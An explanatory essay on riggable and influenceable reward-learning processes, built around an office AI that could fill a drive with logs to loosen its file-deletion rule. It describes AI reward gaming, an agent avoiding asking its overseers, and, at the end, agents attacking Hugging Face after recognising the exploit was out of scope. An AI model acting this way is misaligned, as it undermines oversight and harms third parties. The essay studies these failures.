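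Some learning processes are influenceable without being riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is rewarded if the colour it plays wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for the two colours, so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it is rewarded for, so it hasn't rigged the process in the technical sense, but it can now earn its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

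If an AI learns what counts as "old" from how much room the office needs on Wednesday, the learning process is riggable, because the AI can fill the drive on Tuesday to change the standard. If it learns the standard from the office's needs on Monday, before it had access to the drive, the process is uninfluenceable.

A riggable process can lead an AI to act in ways that are worse by every standard it might adopt. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would produce this behaviour. In the child's case, suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than 1.

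Something similar happens with the drive if the AI loses 1 point for writing the data. If it fills the drive and then deletes 140 files, it scores 139 by the later standard and −61 by the original one. Deleting the same 140 files without filling the drive would score 140 and −60, which is better by both standards. An AI with a riggable process fills the drive anyway, because it is judged by the later standard only if the drive is full.

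Armstrong and colleagues also ran simulations on a small grid, in which an agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope. In one version both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knew this. But until it asked, its official reward function was still an even mixture of the two careers. So it avoided both parents and went for the money, expecting a reward of 4.9. By the parents' actual standard it earned −0.1, while an agent with an uninfluenceable process took the stethoscope and earned 0.9. This is worrying for anyone who relies on an AI to ask. If the office AI counts a file as half-permitted until the manager rules on it, and expects her to say no, it can get more reward by not asking her.

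They offer a general way to make a learning process uninfluenceable, and explain it with an envelope. If people tell an AI to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence what the envelope contains. If they tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. They can instead tell it to maximise what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour if they had not turned the AI on. The AI can still put its own message in the envelope, but it can't learn from that message what would otherwise have been there.

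However, an uninfluenceable process is not enough. Suppose the manager writes down a complete rule on Monday that a file is old after 48 months when the office needs 20 gigabytes, and after 18 months when it needs 200. An AI that has this rule has nothing left to learn, so it cannot rig the learning, but it can still score 140 by filling the drive. Armstrong and colleagues note that the value of any learning process can be expressed as a single reward function, and that nobody can tell from that function whether the process was riggable. So a rule that refers to the office's needs also has to exclude needs the AI created.

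### What later work has added

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) question whether people have settled preferences for an AI to disturb. They describe preferences as layered processes that people construct over time and that interactions, including those with AI, periodically reshape. Their approach uses the same kind of model as Carroll and colleagues and draws on control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that keep changing. This suggests limiting how far and how fast an AI may shift people's preferences, since it can hardly leave them untouched. For the office AI, a limit on logs would be a crude version of this. Such a limit seems sensible for gradual influence, but it should not give the AI permission to shift preferences on purpose as long as it stays within the limit.

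Developers can influence evaluators too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers tried to change how people state their preferences, so that their answers would better fit the assumptions of the algorithm that learns from them. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's judgements of their outputs.) In one experiment, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question designed to encourage answers that fit those assumptions. Unlike in the office AI's case, the designers chose this influence, and they did so to make the answers easier to interpret. But an evaluator's standard may therefore already reflect somebody's influence before the AI does anything.

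### Fixing the target in advance

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that people should assess an AI against intentions or other targets fixed in advance. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and it might be an explicit instruction, a broader goal or an outcome the person would have endorsed. If people can reconstruct it once they know the outcome, they can call almost any harm "unintended". He compares this to negligence law, which judges an act by what the person could have known at the time and not simply by how it turned out.

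His example is an AI that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its designers might well have thought this was just what they wanted. If transformers caused severe harm decades later, the original AI would count as misaligned under a test based on consequences. By the same reasoning, the manager can reject an AI's appeal to later consequences in its own favour. Großmann calls it "performative target shift" when an AI's actions influence the preferences and values by which people judge its later behaviour. Filling the drive is a simple example.

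Fixing a target in advance still leaves open which target to fix. On Monday the manager could settle on any of these:

- Files untouched for 48 months are old, whatever happens.
- The cut-off depends on how much room the office needs when the AI acts.
- The cut-off depends on how much room the office would have needed without the AI's influence.

The first choice is safe but rigid, and the second rewards the AI for filling the drive. The third gives the answers most people would want in both cases. If the AI fills the drive, the office would otherwise have needed only 20 gigabytes, so the cut-off stays at 48 months. If the office fills it, the office needs 200 gigabytes with or without the AI, so the cut-off falls to 18 months. The third choice is also compatible with Großmann's principle, because the manager can decide to use this rule before she knows what cut-off it will give.

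Somebody still has to determine what would have happened without the AI's influence. Carroll and colleagues say that an AI influences a person's reward function if it makes that function evolve differently, in probability, from how it would have evolved had the AI always done nothing. This definition is useful because it covers accidents as well as manipulation, and an AI might write 180 gigabytes of logs for no particular reason.

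But doing nothing isn't always a well-defined option. A recommender, for example, has to show its users something. In its clickbait example, the paper treats ordinary news as the equivalent of inaction and calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. It also reports that researchers who study how social media platforms amplify content have used several baselines, including posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations and no platform at all.

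The same difficulty arises in the office example, where "without the AI" could mean that the AI was never installed, that it was installed but idle, or that a human assistant did the same job. A human assistant might have made 30 gigabytes of sensible backups. The office would then have needed 50 gigabytes, rather than the 20 it would have needed under the other two readings, so the cut-offs might differ.

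The case is more awkward if the AI helped write the bid that won the video contract. Without the AI, the office would have no contract, so on a strict reading nobody would need room for film and the cut-off would stay at 48 months. The manager would find that absurd, because she wanted the contract and now has film to store. One could count only influence that the AI exerted in order to change the standard, but that would allow changes caused by careless logs.

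The baseline can also exclude good influence. Suppose the AI correctly tells the manager that the law no longer requires the office to keep certain records, and she decides that they can be discarded sooner. She would not have decided this without the AI, but her new standard is better informed than the old one. The natural shifts objective has a similar weakness, since it excludes the AI helping people develop better preferences than they otherwise would.

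These difficulties don't affect the original case much, because on any sensible baseline the office would have managed without 180 gigabytes of pointless logs. They matter more in cases like the contract. There, it seems better for the AI to keep to the original standard until it has asked the manager, and to tell her how it helped create the need so that she can take this into account in making a new decision. This is less convenient than letting the AI adjust by itself, but nobody has to work out what a different office would have done.

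Armstrong and colleagues point out a drawback of asking. If people can modify what an AI is learning while it runs, the learning process will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process fully uninfluenceable, people have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. An office manager can't do that for every file, and she probably wouldn't want an AI that could never learn from her second thoughts. But if she can correct it, she has to accept some risk that it will influence her corrections.

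### Knowing how the boundary moves

An AI that knew only that the cut-off was 48 months would know little about what the manager intended. Graff observes that someone with no idea what Smith's purposes are should neither accept nor reject the principle that one grain of coffee fewer would still be enough. Likewise, the AI can't tell whether the video contract matters unless it knows what the manager wants the room for. If her intention depends on context, knowing it fully means knowing how its boundary would vary across situations, including ones the AI might bring about itself.

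That knowledge is useful whatever the AI is trying to do. If it wants to carry out the instruction, it can tell which deletions are safe and avoid writing data that would add to the office's need for space. If it wants to delete as many files as possible, it can work out which change to the drive would make people most willing to lose them. An AI with either goal could predict equally well that a need for 200 gigabytes would lower the cut-off to 18 months.

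Full knowledge gives an AI a reason to stop manipulating only if it cares about staying within the manager's intention. If her intention excludes needs that the AI creates, an AI that knows this also knows that filling the drive won't bring any more files within her intention. But an AI that cares about its score would care more about whether anybody will find out where the data came from.

An incident Großmann describes suggests that an AI can know a limit and still not respect it. AI agents from OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, investigated and reported that agents recognised the attack was unintended and took part anyway. One wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then added that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, and decided to continue. An agent's writing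 may not fully explain its actions, but this agent had identified the boundary before crossing it.
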